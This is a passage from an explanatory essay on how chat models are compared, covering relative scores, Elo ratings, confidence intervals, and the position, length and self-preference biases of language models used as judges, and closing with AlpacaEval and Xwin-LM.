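| MT-Bench, marked by GPT-4 | 6.39 | 8.99 | 6.39 ÷ 8.99 = 71% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 52.1 | 86.4 | 52.1 ÷ 86.4 = 60% |
| MMLU after removing chance | 27.1 | 61.4 | 27.1 ÷ 61.4 = 44% |
| AGIEval, professional and academic exams | 29.3 | 62.0 | 29.3 ÷ 62.0 = 47% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning tasks | 23.3 | 67.4 | 23.3 ÷ 67.4 = 35% |
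| Chatbot Arena, votes by the public | 1061 | 1227 | 28% (expected win rate) |

The last row is a win rate, on which two equal models would each get 50%, so it can't be compared directly with the other rows. Even without it, the other six rows range from 35% to 74%. The two highest figures are the ones based on a judge's marks.

Random guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, which is already 29% of GPT-4's score. Subtracting those 25 points from both models' scores lowers Vicuna's share of GPT-4's score from 60% to 44%. The same correction has a larger effect on AGIEval, a set of questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT (the American law school admission test). These questions have four or five options, so guessing would get about 22.5% right on average. Vicuna's 29.3% is only about 7 points above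 that, compared with about 40 for GPT-4, so its corrected share is roughly 17%.

The scoring of the exam and reasoning tests also worked against Vicuna. The researchers counted only the first capital letter in each response as the model's choice, so a response that began "The answer is B" was marked wrong because its first capital letter is T. On deduction puzzles with seven objects, Vicuna scored 1.2%, while guessing would give about 14%. A model that reasons badly should still do about as well as guessing, so many of these responses were probably in the wrong format. GPT-4 also had an advantage because its training data included some BIG-Bench material. The 35% therefore exaggerates the gap in reasoning, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

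The versions of Vicuna may also differ. Mukherjee's team used the version current on 21 April 2023, while LMSYS released a retrained series with its June table. This could account for a few points, but hardly for a spread of almost 40.

*Lion* reports a similar pattern. Lion-13B averaged 98% of ChatGPT's marks on the Vicuna questions, but only 72.5% of ChatGPT's score on AGIEval and 74% on BIG-Bench Hard, with the same first-capital-letter rule. FLAN v2 showed the reverse at 33 billion parameters. It beat Guanaco on MMLU by 59.2 to 57.0, but its relative score on the Vicuna questions was 38%, compared with Guanaco's 97.8%. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a strong MMLU result doesn't imply a strong chatbot, or vice versa. A judge's marks and an exam measure partly different things, and "percentage of quality" could refer to either.

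### Elo ratings and win rates

Chatbot Arena is a public site where a visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By June 2023, it had collected 42,000 votes. LMSYS turned these into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, then A's expected win rate against B, with a draw counted as half a win, is

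$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Vicuna-13B had a rating of 1061 and GPT-4 had 1227, a difference of 166. Dividing 166 by 400 gives 0.415, and 10 to the power of 0.415 is 2.6. Vicuna's expected win rate against GPT-4 is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2.6), or about 28%.

The ratings themselves come from updating after every contest. The winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number, in proportion to how surprising the result was:

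$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales how much each result changes the rating. Dettmers and colleagues started every model at 1,000 and used $K = 32$. With these settings, Vicuna would lose about 9 points if GPT-4 beat it, as the ratings predict, and gain about 23 if it won.

Saying that a model has "86% of GPT-4's Elo" is meaningless, because only differences between Elo ratings have meaning. When every model starts at 1,000, Vicuna's rating of 1,061 is 86% of GPT-4's 1,227. If every model had started at 2,000, the two ratings would be 2,061 and 2,227, and Vicuna would be at 93% with the same expected win rate.

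Win rates can make a gap look much larger than relative scores do. On the Vicuna questions, Guanaco 65B's marks imply about 87% of GPT-4's total. When GPT-4 instead picked the better answer to the same questions, Guanaco's rating was 1022 and GPT-4's was 1348, which gives Guanaco an expected win rate of 13%. The human judges' ratings give about 30%. In Moniri and colleagues' debates, GPT-3.5 got 385 marks and GPT-4 got 424, a relative score of 91%. But a model had to come out ahead over both debates to win a topic, and GPT-3.5 won only one topic to GPT-4's 14, with ten ties. Even that one win may be a mistake in the records, since GPT-4 led 9 to 7 in one of the topic's two debates.

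A model can have a high relative score and a low win rate because a win rate ignores how much better each winning answer is. If GPT-4 gets a 9 on every question and another model gets an 8, the other model has a relative score of 89% and a win rate of zero. Which number is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. For someone who needs a decent draft of an email, a small but consistent difference may not matter, and the win rate would exaggerate it. Someone choosing a model for work where small faults cause problems would care more about that difference.

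Pairwise comparisons don't need a scale with a true zero, but they don't measure absolute quality. Two models can be evenly matched whether both are poor or both are excellent. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) notes that GPT-4's Arena rating, 1162 at the time, shows that it is stronger than a lower-rated model, but not whether it makes things up 1% or 50% of the time.

### What a ratio hides near the ceiling

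Even an exam with a true zero and equal steps can give a misleading ratio if the reference model is close to full marks. Suppose GPT-4 scores 95 out of 100 and a small model reaches 95% of that. The small model scores 90.25, so it makes 9.75 errors per 100 questions, compared with GPT-4's 5. That is almost twice as many. In general, if the reference model scores $s$ out of 100 and the other model reaches a fraction $r$ of its score, then

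$$\frac{\text{errors of the model}}{\text{errors of the reference}} = \frac{100 - r s}{100 - s}$$

With $r$ fixed at 0.95, the model makes 5% more errors than the reference on a hard test where the reference scores 50, but almost six times as many on an easy test where it scores 99. The error count usually matters more than the ratio to a user who has to find and correct the mistakes. The distinction becomes more important as models improve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes MMLU and similar large benchmarks as largely saturated, meaning many models already score near the top.

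Judges' marks also have a ceiling. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so no model could get more than 111% of its score. As with exams, counting lost marks makes the gap between models look larger. Vicuna got 71% of GPT-4's marks on MT-Bench, but it lost 3.61 marks per answer to GPT-4's 1.01, about 3.5 times as many. In the original announcement, Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's score but lost about 50% more marks, 162 out of 800 compared with 107. These comparisons assume that a 10 is a perfect answer, but the instructions to the judge don't define what a 10 means.

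### How much could be chance?

A different set of 80 questions would have given different totals. Guanaco's score of 99.3% has a margin of 4.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 94.9% to 103.7%. An interval calculated this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Guanaco's result therefore fits a model five points worse than ChatGPT about as well as one almost four points better.

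Dettmers and colleagues suspected that Guanaco's interval was wide because the meaning of the marks was unclear, but the small number of questions must also contribute. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so if Guanaco's follows this rule, cutting it from 4.4 points to 1 would take about 1,550 questions.

The pairwise contests that the researchers recommended instead need many questions too. If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent contests, the standard error of its win rate, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

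$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points for the 80 Vicuna questions and 1.8 for the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the margins are 11 and 3.5 points. For Vicuna's 45% against ChatGPT, the interval runs from 34% to 56%.

Results for single categories are much less precise still. With ten questions, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. *Lion* reports that its model leads the other imitation models by at least 32.32% in the mathematics category of the Vicuna questions. That category has only three questions, according to the BayLing team's count, so the two decimal places are meaningless and a few marks on one or two answers could produce much of the lead.

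A very small reported error can mislead if it covers only one source of chance. Dettmers and colleagues list an interval of ±1 for each Elo rating based on GPT-4's choices. They calculated the ratings 10,000 times with the contests in different random orders, and the ±1 apparently reflects only the effect of that order. But all the contests used the same 80 questions. For a single pair of evenly matched models, a standard error of 5.6 percentage points in the win rate corresponds to about 39 Elo points. Guanaco's 56-point lead over ChatGPT is therefore much less certain than the printed intervals suggest.

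### Error bars in later work

Developers still often publish scores without a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate and report one for language models. It recommends adjusting the calculation when questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. MT-Bench's 160 marks come from 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so a margin of error calculated as if there were 160 unrelated questions would probably be too small.

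Bowyer and colleagues tested how well the usual formulas work on small benchmarks. They simulated models whose true accuracy they knew, tested each on 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often the calculated interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formulas did worse on shorter tests, and neither the simple formula nor Miller's version for grouped questions was reliable when data were scarce.

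A difference of 2.5 points at 100 questions is modest, and the calculations above are reliable enough for win rates near 50%. The formula fails badly near 0% and 100%. If a model wins all 80 of its contests, $p(1-p)$ and therefore the standard error are zero, so the model seems certain to win every future contest. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation or the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem. For 80 wins out of 80, the Wilson interval runs from about 95% to 100%.

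Their paper also gives a better way to compare two models that answered the same questions. The researcher subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each question, then calculates the standard error of those differences. A question that is hard for both models lowers both marks and has little effect on the difference, so this method can often detect a smaller gap with the same data. The Vicuna procedure produces the paired marks this calculation needs, but the announcement gives only the totals.

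Asking more questions reduces only random error. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that if a judge consistently favours certain answers, more comparisons produce a narrower interval around the wrong value. They reanalysed MT-Bench data with a statistical model that accounts for such bias, and the resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the ordinary one. If there were no ties, the two rankings put about one in ten pairs of models in opposite orders.

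### Are the steps equal, and does it matter?

Katoch and colleagues also object to averaging the marks at all. Marks from 1 to 10 are ordinal, which means that they put answers in order without guaranteeing that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The researchers use a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates the size of each step from the data. In it, the probabilities that an answer gets the mark $k$ rather than the next lower mark are related by

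$$\ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the model that wrote the answer, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, $\alpha$ is the severity of the judge and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach that particular mark. If the steps were equal, the values of $\tau_k$ would be evenly spaced. An ordinary average assumes that they are.

The marks may still rank the models correctly, and the evidence for this is fairly good. LMSYS reported that MT-Bench scores correlate highly with Arena ratings. For the 20 models in its June 2023 table that have both, the rank correlation is 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orders. When Moniri and colleagues ranked nine models by GPT-4's verdicts in the debates, only three of the 36 pairs were in a different order from the Arena's. Agreement was weaker on the Vicuna questions, where the Guanaco study found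 a rank correlation of 0.55 between GPT-4's ratings and those of human judges.

The steps on the MT-Bench scale may even be roughly equal, at least when scores are averaged over many answers. One additional mark corresponds to 54 points of Arena rating between base LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B, 70 between Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B, and 64 between Vicuna-13B and GPT-4. This is a rough check with four models, but it suggests that the lack of a zero distorts the percentages more than any inequality in the steps does. The claim that Vicuna was 2.6 marks behind GPT-4 on MT-Bench is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it had 71% of GPT-4's quality.

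Models with similar scores can end up in the wrong order. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 on MT-Bench and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, scored 7.90, but Arena voters put Claude 48 rating points ahead, which gives it an expected win rate of 57%. More recent work on other material finds that orders are more stable than positions on a scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared a hate speech scale built from language models' ratings with one built from people's. The two scales ranked comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.916, but placed some of the rating items differently.

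The marks also depend on the grading scale and on which model acts as judge. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had language models and people score the same answers on three scales, and the two groups agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute marks to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. A developer who reruns an old comparison with a newer judge could therefore get a different percentage for the same answers.

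## Is a language model a fair judge of other models' answers?

The main evidence for GPT-4 as a judge comes from the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues had six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answer the benchmark's 80 questions, then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of answers. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

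When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's verdict. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. (GPT-4 writes fluent reasons, so it may have talked some of them out of a correct choice.)

### What the 85% leaves out

The 85% covers only the comparisons in which neither side declared a tie. GPT-4 also had an advantage over the people. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and recorded a tie if its verdicts conflicted. The 85% therefore excludes the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself, whereas the developers of Vicuna and Orca counted every verdict from a single order. With all votes included, agreement is much lower:

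| Votes counted | Agreement by chance | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, no ties | 50% | 85% | 81% |
| First question, all votes | 33% | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up question, all votes | 33% | 66% | 67% |

GPT-4's verdicts match a person's about as often as another person's do, which is good for a judge that costs a few cents. But they differ from that person's on a third of the comparisons.

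Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If two judges agree on a share $p_o$ of the cases and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Using the chance rates in the table, GPT-4's kappa with people is 0.70 when ties are excluded and 0.49 when all votes are counted.

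Agreement also depends on how far apart the two models are in quality. With ties excluded, it was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs in the study and about 70% for the closest. A claim that one model has 95% of another's quality usually concerns a fairly close pair, so the 70% figure is more relevant than the 85%.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of Vicuna and ChatGPT, the two models compared in Vicuna's 92% figure. Three of the researchers independently decided whether Vicuna had won, tied or lost on each of the 80 Vicuna questions, and the majority opinion became the standard. GPT-4, with the original Vicuna prompt, matched that standard on 52.7% of the questions. A single researcher matched it on 71.7%, but this comparison favors the researchers because each of them helped to form the majority.

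Agreement between GPT-4 and human raters also varies by type of task. In Hugging Face's 2023 article *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, GPT-4 and paid annotators compared four open chatbots on 327 prompts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 for brainstorming but only 0.33 for code. They still ranked the four chatbots in the same order, with Vicuna first and Dolly last. Averaging over a few hundred prompts largely cancels out random rating errors but doesn't remove a bias.

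### Position bias

Wang and colleagues used the Vicuna prompt to have GPT-4 compare Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to each question twice, once in each order. Vicuna won 51.3% of the questions when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second. The two verdicts conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions, although the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order. ChatGPT was a far worse judge, picking Vicuna on 2.5% of the questions when Vicuna's answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. A developer who used ChatGPT as the judge and put Vicuna's answers second could therefore have reported that Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions.

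Position bias has the most effect when the answers are close in quality. Vicuna beat the weaker Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions from either position, and GPT-4's verdicts conflicted on only four. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also reports most of the position bias on close pairs, for judges comparing how easily students could understand two texts.

Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking a judge to compare the two answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs and favoured the first answer on 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 24% and favoured the first answer on 75%. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in this test but the second in Wang's, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the prompt as well as the judge.

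The order of the answers affects relative scores less than win rates, but often by as much as the gap being claimed. Moving to first place raised the score by about five points for Guanaco 65B and almost eight for Vicuna on the WizardLM prompts. The effect varies between models, so a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In the Guanaco comparison, moving to first place raised the score of a 65-billion-parameter model trained on FLAN v2 from 37.0% to 59.6%, while the same move lowered GPT-4's score by about nine points.

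Telling a language model to correct for its bias doesn't reliably make it a fair judge. On Hugging Face's scale from 1 (first answer much better) to 8 (second much better), GPT-4 gave a score of 1 far too often. The team added a warning about this bias to the prompt and asked GPT-4 to correct for it. GPT-4 then favored the second answer instead, though somewhat less strongly.

### Length and formatting

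One of Hugging Face's prompts asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. A person had answered "Fiction". The Koala chatbot wrote a paragraph about a romance with elements of magical realism and described the heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men. GPT-4 gave Koala the strongest possible preference and called its answer "more detailed and accurate". Preferring Koala's answer may be defensible because "Fiction" gives little information, but GPT-4 missed an obvious mistake.

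Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer a longer answer when the extra length adds no information. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original, so that a list of five points became a list of ten that made each point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on two. GPT-4 can therefore recognise crude repetition, but the test doesn't show how it treats an answer that is longer because it adds plausible detail.

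Among later judge models, the preference for longer answers varies by model family. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare 50 answers with versions almost three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Soumik made the shorter answer incomplete by cutting off its end, all five models chose the full one at least 88% of the time.

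*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from 21 judges on MT-Bench. For every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models, the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011. But the test used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, and the two effects can hide each other. Soumik's test is better evidence about the judge because it keeps the content roughly fixed, although it has only 50 pairs.

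Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When the content was identical, four of the five judges strongly preferred the version with headings and bullet points to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who read 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. A fine-tuned model can pick up such habits from its training examples, so its marks may improve without any improvement in what it knows. (AlpacaEval later added a statistical correction for length, but that wouldn't remove a preference for bullet points.)

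### Marking mathematics

Zheng's team also asked GPT-4 to judge answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 verdicts. In one published example, it could solve the problem when asked separately but got it wrong after reading the two answers.

The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out its own solution before judging. This cut the failures to six, but GPT-4 often copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. The best method, which left three failures, was to have GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing either answer and then include that solution in the judging prompt. Ten questions are too few for a precise failure rate, but a fall from 14 to 3 is large. The original Vicuna procedure did not include reference solutions like these, which is one reason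 to distrust its scores for mathematics and code.

Position bias persists on hard technical material. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when that proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in proofs, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so the model chose the first proof almost regardless of its content.

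### Does a judge favour its own answers?

In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues couldn't determine whether language models favour their own answers when judging. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models more than people did, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. In the Guanaco team's tournament, GPT-4 had an Elo rating of 1348 when it was the judge and 1176 when people were.

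These gaps are hard to interpret because GPT-4 was also the best model in both tests. A judge that detects errors human readers miss would give GPT-4 more wins than human readers do, even without favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two explanations. Researchers take questions where the judge's own answer is worse than the other model's and count how often the judge picks it anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a model of similar ability and count again. Only the difference between the two counts is self-preference, because when a question is too hard for the judge, it will choose bad answers whoever wrote them.

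Controlled studies have so far disagreed about whether language models favor their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave other models' answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored their own answers significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and one Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

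*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge it tested favoured its own answers. Its main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the difference. The effect was largest for two GPT judges, whose answers ranked only second and fourth overall. If the outside judges also favour their own answers, they rank other models' answers lower, which could exaggerate the effect. Self-preference probably exists in some judges on some tasks, but nobody can assume a standard size for it.

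### Preference leakage

In most percentage claims, the judge scores a model that learned from the judge or from a closely related model. Orca learned partly from GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 then scored it. Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names the bias that can result. The term applies when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, belong to the same family, or one is derived from the other. The paper found that judges favoured models trained on such data across several benchmarks, and that this bias was harder to detect than previously identified ones. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't expose it, because the judge favours the same answer in either position.

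A teacher model used as the judge may favor its student's answers even if the two models aren't identical. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges preferred models from their own family, including one study that adjusted for answer quality. According to *Beyond the Surface* (2025), both the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training influence self-preference, and an imitation model may share both with its teacher.

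A ratio such as "88% of GPT-4" could be too high or too low, because leakage would raise the imitation model's marks while self-preference would raise GPT-4's. The distortion is clearer when an imitation model is compared with an unrelated one.

Hugging Face added answers written by trained people to its comparison. GPT-4 ranked them (Elo 940) below the answers from Vicuna (1148) and Koala (1097). The team suspected that models trained on other models' outputs had an unfair advantage. Length probably explains part of the result, since half of the human answers had 42 tokens or fewer. The Open Assistant model, which was trained on people's writing, also ranked slightly above the human answers. Guanaco 65B, which had no GPT answers in its training data, got higher marks from GPT-4 than Vicuna did. Training on other models' outputs may have helped the imitation models, but a model could score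 well without it.

### Human raters disagree too

Many of these studies treat human opinion as the standard, and the Guanaco team's experiment shows how shaky that can be. The team paid workers on Mechanical Turk to compare the answers of eight models to the Vicuna questions, with three workers for each pair. It then calculated Elo ratings from their choices and from GPT-4's:

| Model | Rating from people | Rating from GPT-4 |
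|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 913 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 |
| Bard | 909 | 902 |

Crowd workers ranked Guanaco 7B, the smallest Guanaco model, third, just above Guanaco 33B and 94 Elo points above ChatGPT. Their ratings imply that Guanaco 7B would beat ChatGPT about 63% of the time, while GPT-4's ratings imply 38%. Guanaco 7B scored only 36.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and GPT-3.5 scores 70%. GPT-4's ratings of this model therefore seem more plausible than those of the crowd workers, who can mistake a confident style for a correct answer.

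This one model accounts for most of the disagreement between the two rankings. Recalculating from the table gives a rank correlation of 0.62 for all eight models and 0.96 without Guanaco 7B. (The team itself reported 0.55 for the full set.)

On individual questions, the workers agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (a version of the measure for more than two raters). GPT-4's agreement with their majority was weaker, at 0.25. Using experts might not have resolved the disagreement, since the researchers themselves often disagreed about whether ChatGPT's or Guanaco 65B's answers were better. When two answers are similar in quality, there may be no correct choice between them.

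### What the remedies gain

Wang and colleagues tested several remedies against their own majority opinion of Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers. Under the Vicuna prompt, the judge gives its marks before its reasons, so the reasons can't influence the marks. The first remedy is to have the judge give its reasons first. The next ones average several sets of marks, with the answers shown in one order or in both. The costs below are for all 80 questions.

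| Method | Agreement with the majority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, marks before reasons | 52.7% | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, reasons before marks | 56.5% | $2.00 |
| The same, averaged over six samples in one order | 60.9% | $6.38 |
| The same, three samples in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| The same, with people checking 20% of the questions | 73.8% | $23.10 |
| One person, on average | 71.7% | $30.00 |

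Having the judge write its reasons first adds no cost and raised agreement by about four points. Judging the answers in both orders raised agreement by only 1.6 points, or roughly one question out of 80, compared with spending the same money on six samples in one order. Using both orders improves fairness more than agreement, because neither model can benefit from its place in the prompt.

To choose the questions for people to check, the researchers looked at how much GPT-4's six verdicts varied. If $p_w$, $p_t$ and $p_l$ are the shares of wins, ties and losses among them, the entropy is

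$$H = -\left(p_w \log p_w + p_t \log p_t + p_l \log p_l\right)$$

The value is zero if all six verdicts agree and highest if they are evenly split, so people read the questions with the highest values. The resulting 73.8% looks better than a single person's result, but the human verdicts on those 16 questions apparently came from the same three people who set the standard. If so, their verdicts would match the standard automatically. The method is sensible, but this test probably overstates its benefit.

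Recording a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagree can make a judge less accurate. Soumik tested this rule on LLMBar, a set of questions on which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Accuracy fell for all five judges, and GPT-4o dropped from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie is never correct on these questions, so judges lost points they might have earned with a single verdict.

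On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, Soumik got the best results by having the judge model compare the answers in both orders, give written reasons, and mark five criteria separately. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest of the five models, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

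Marking each answer separately, as MT-Bench does for its scores, removes any effect from the order of the answers, but the order of the possible marks can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that choose a mark from a list of five. Some picked the mark at the top of the list too often, and others the mark at the bottom. Shuffling the list evened out this bias, but it brought the marks detectably closer to people's in only eight of twelve tests.

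A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. In Norman's study, the small model Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again (reliability 0.992), yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on a judge test it with the answers in both orders, run it at least three times, report kappa as well as raw agreement, and use at least two benchmarks.

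### Judges in 2026

The strongest judges now have much less position bias than GPT-4 had in 2023. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two judges from an earlier study and five current ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, and at most 6 for the current ones.

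Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, may have almost no position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call them "nearly immune" in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. But they tested this by moving the correct option in multiple-choice questions and the relevant document in a long prompt, not by asking the models to judge other models' answers. In Norman's study, GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning switched off and still chose one position about 58% of the time. It's a fair guess that reasoning would have removed this bias, but the study didn't test it.

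Soumik's finding that position bias has become negligible calls for similar caution, because it comes from pairs of identical answers. In 2023, GPT-4 already declared a tie whenever two answers were identical, but its verdicts were inconsistent on 35% of pairs that were only similar.

The current judges in Lukassen's study penalize padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded, and sometimes reject the better answer because it is padded. An emotional tone or an invented citation still changes their verdicts about as much as it did with the older models.

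Model judges have improved far more at recognising correct answers than at predicting what people like. On JudgeBench, where each comparison has an objectively correct verdict, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time. On the MT-Bench votes, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time when ties were excluded, no better than GPT-4 in 2023. Their highest kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the percentages and kappa to chance agreement, but the percentages exclude ties and the kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement on all votes, close to GPT-4's 66%. A better judge can hardly raise that figure if two people agree only 63% to 67% of the time.

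Small models are still unreliable judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict, and on 28% of the tasks more than 20% did. A majority vote needed about 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial majority. The answers were deliberately close in quality. Their order also varied at random, so position bias may explain some of the changes in verdict.

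A small judge's position bias can also vary with the kind of text it compares. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on MT-Bench, where it chose one position about 54% of the time. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the summaries affected 908 of its verdicts, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second.

Typed decision models, an even cheaper kind of judge, appeared in 2026. They return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found that current language-model judges typically cost 37 times as much. All eight decision models they tested had position bias, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Presenting the answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the position bias at twice the price, but it doesn't correct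 the effect of tone.

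## Can a model be tuned to score well with the judge?

A judge's biases do more harm once developers can see its scores and train their models to raise them. Stanford researchers built AlpacaEval as a quick test for their own work on Alpaca. It became a public ranking that developers of open models competed to lead, which gave them the opportunity to tune their models for its judge.

The test has 805 instructions that resemble what visitors typed into Alpaca's web demo. A model's score is its win rate when a judge compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software puts the two answers in random order to avoid position bias and counts identical answers as half a win.

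A win rate from AlpacaEval means little unless the reader knows which baseline it refers to. The first baseline was Davinci-003. AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and win rates fell sharply. *Xwin-LM* (Ni, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 93.8% on the first AlpacaEval, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scores only 15.8% on the second.

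### Xwin-LM against GPT-4

In September 2023, the Xwin-LM team released a 70-billion-parameter model it had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and announced it as the first to surpass GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The figures below come from the model card (the description published with the weights), except the MMLU scores of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which come from other tests.

| Model | Win rate against Davinci-003 | Win rate against GPT-4 | MMLU |
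|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM-70B | 95.57% | 60.61% | 69.6 |
| GPT-4 | 95.28% | 50.00% | 86.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 92.66% | 51.19% | 63.9 |
| Xwin-LM-13B | 91.76% | 55.30% | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT | 89.37% | 16.60% | 70.0 |
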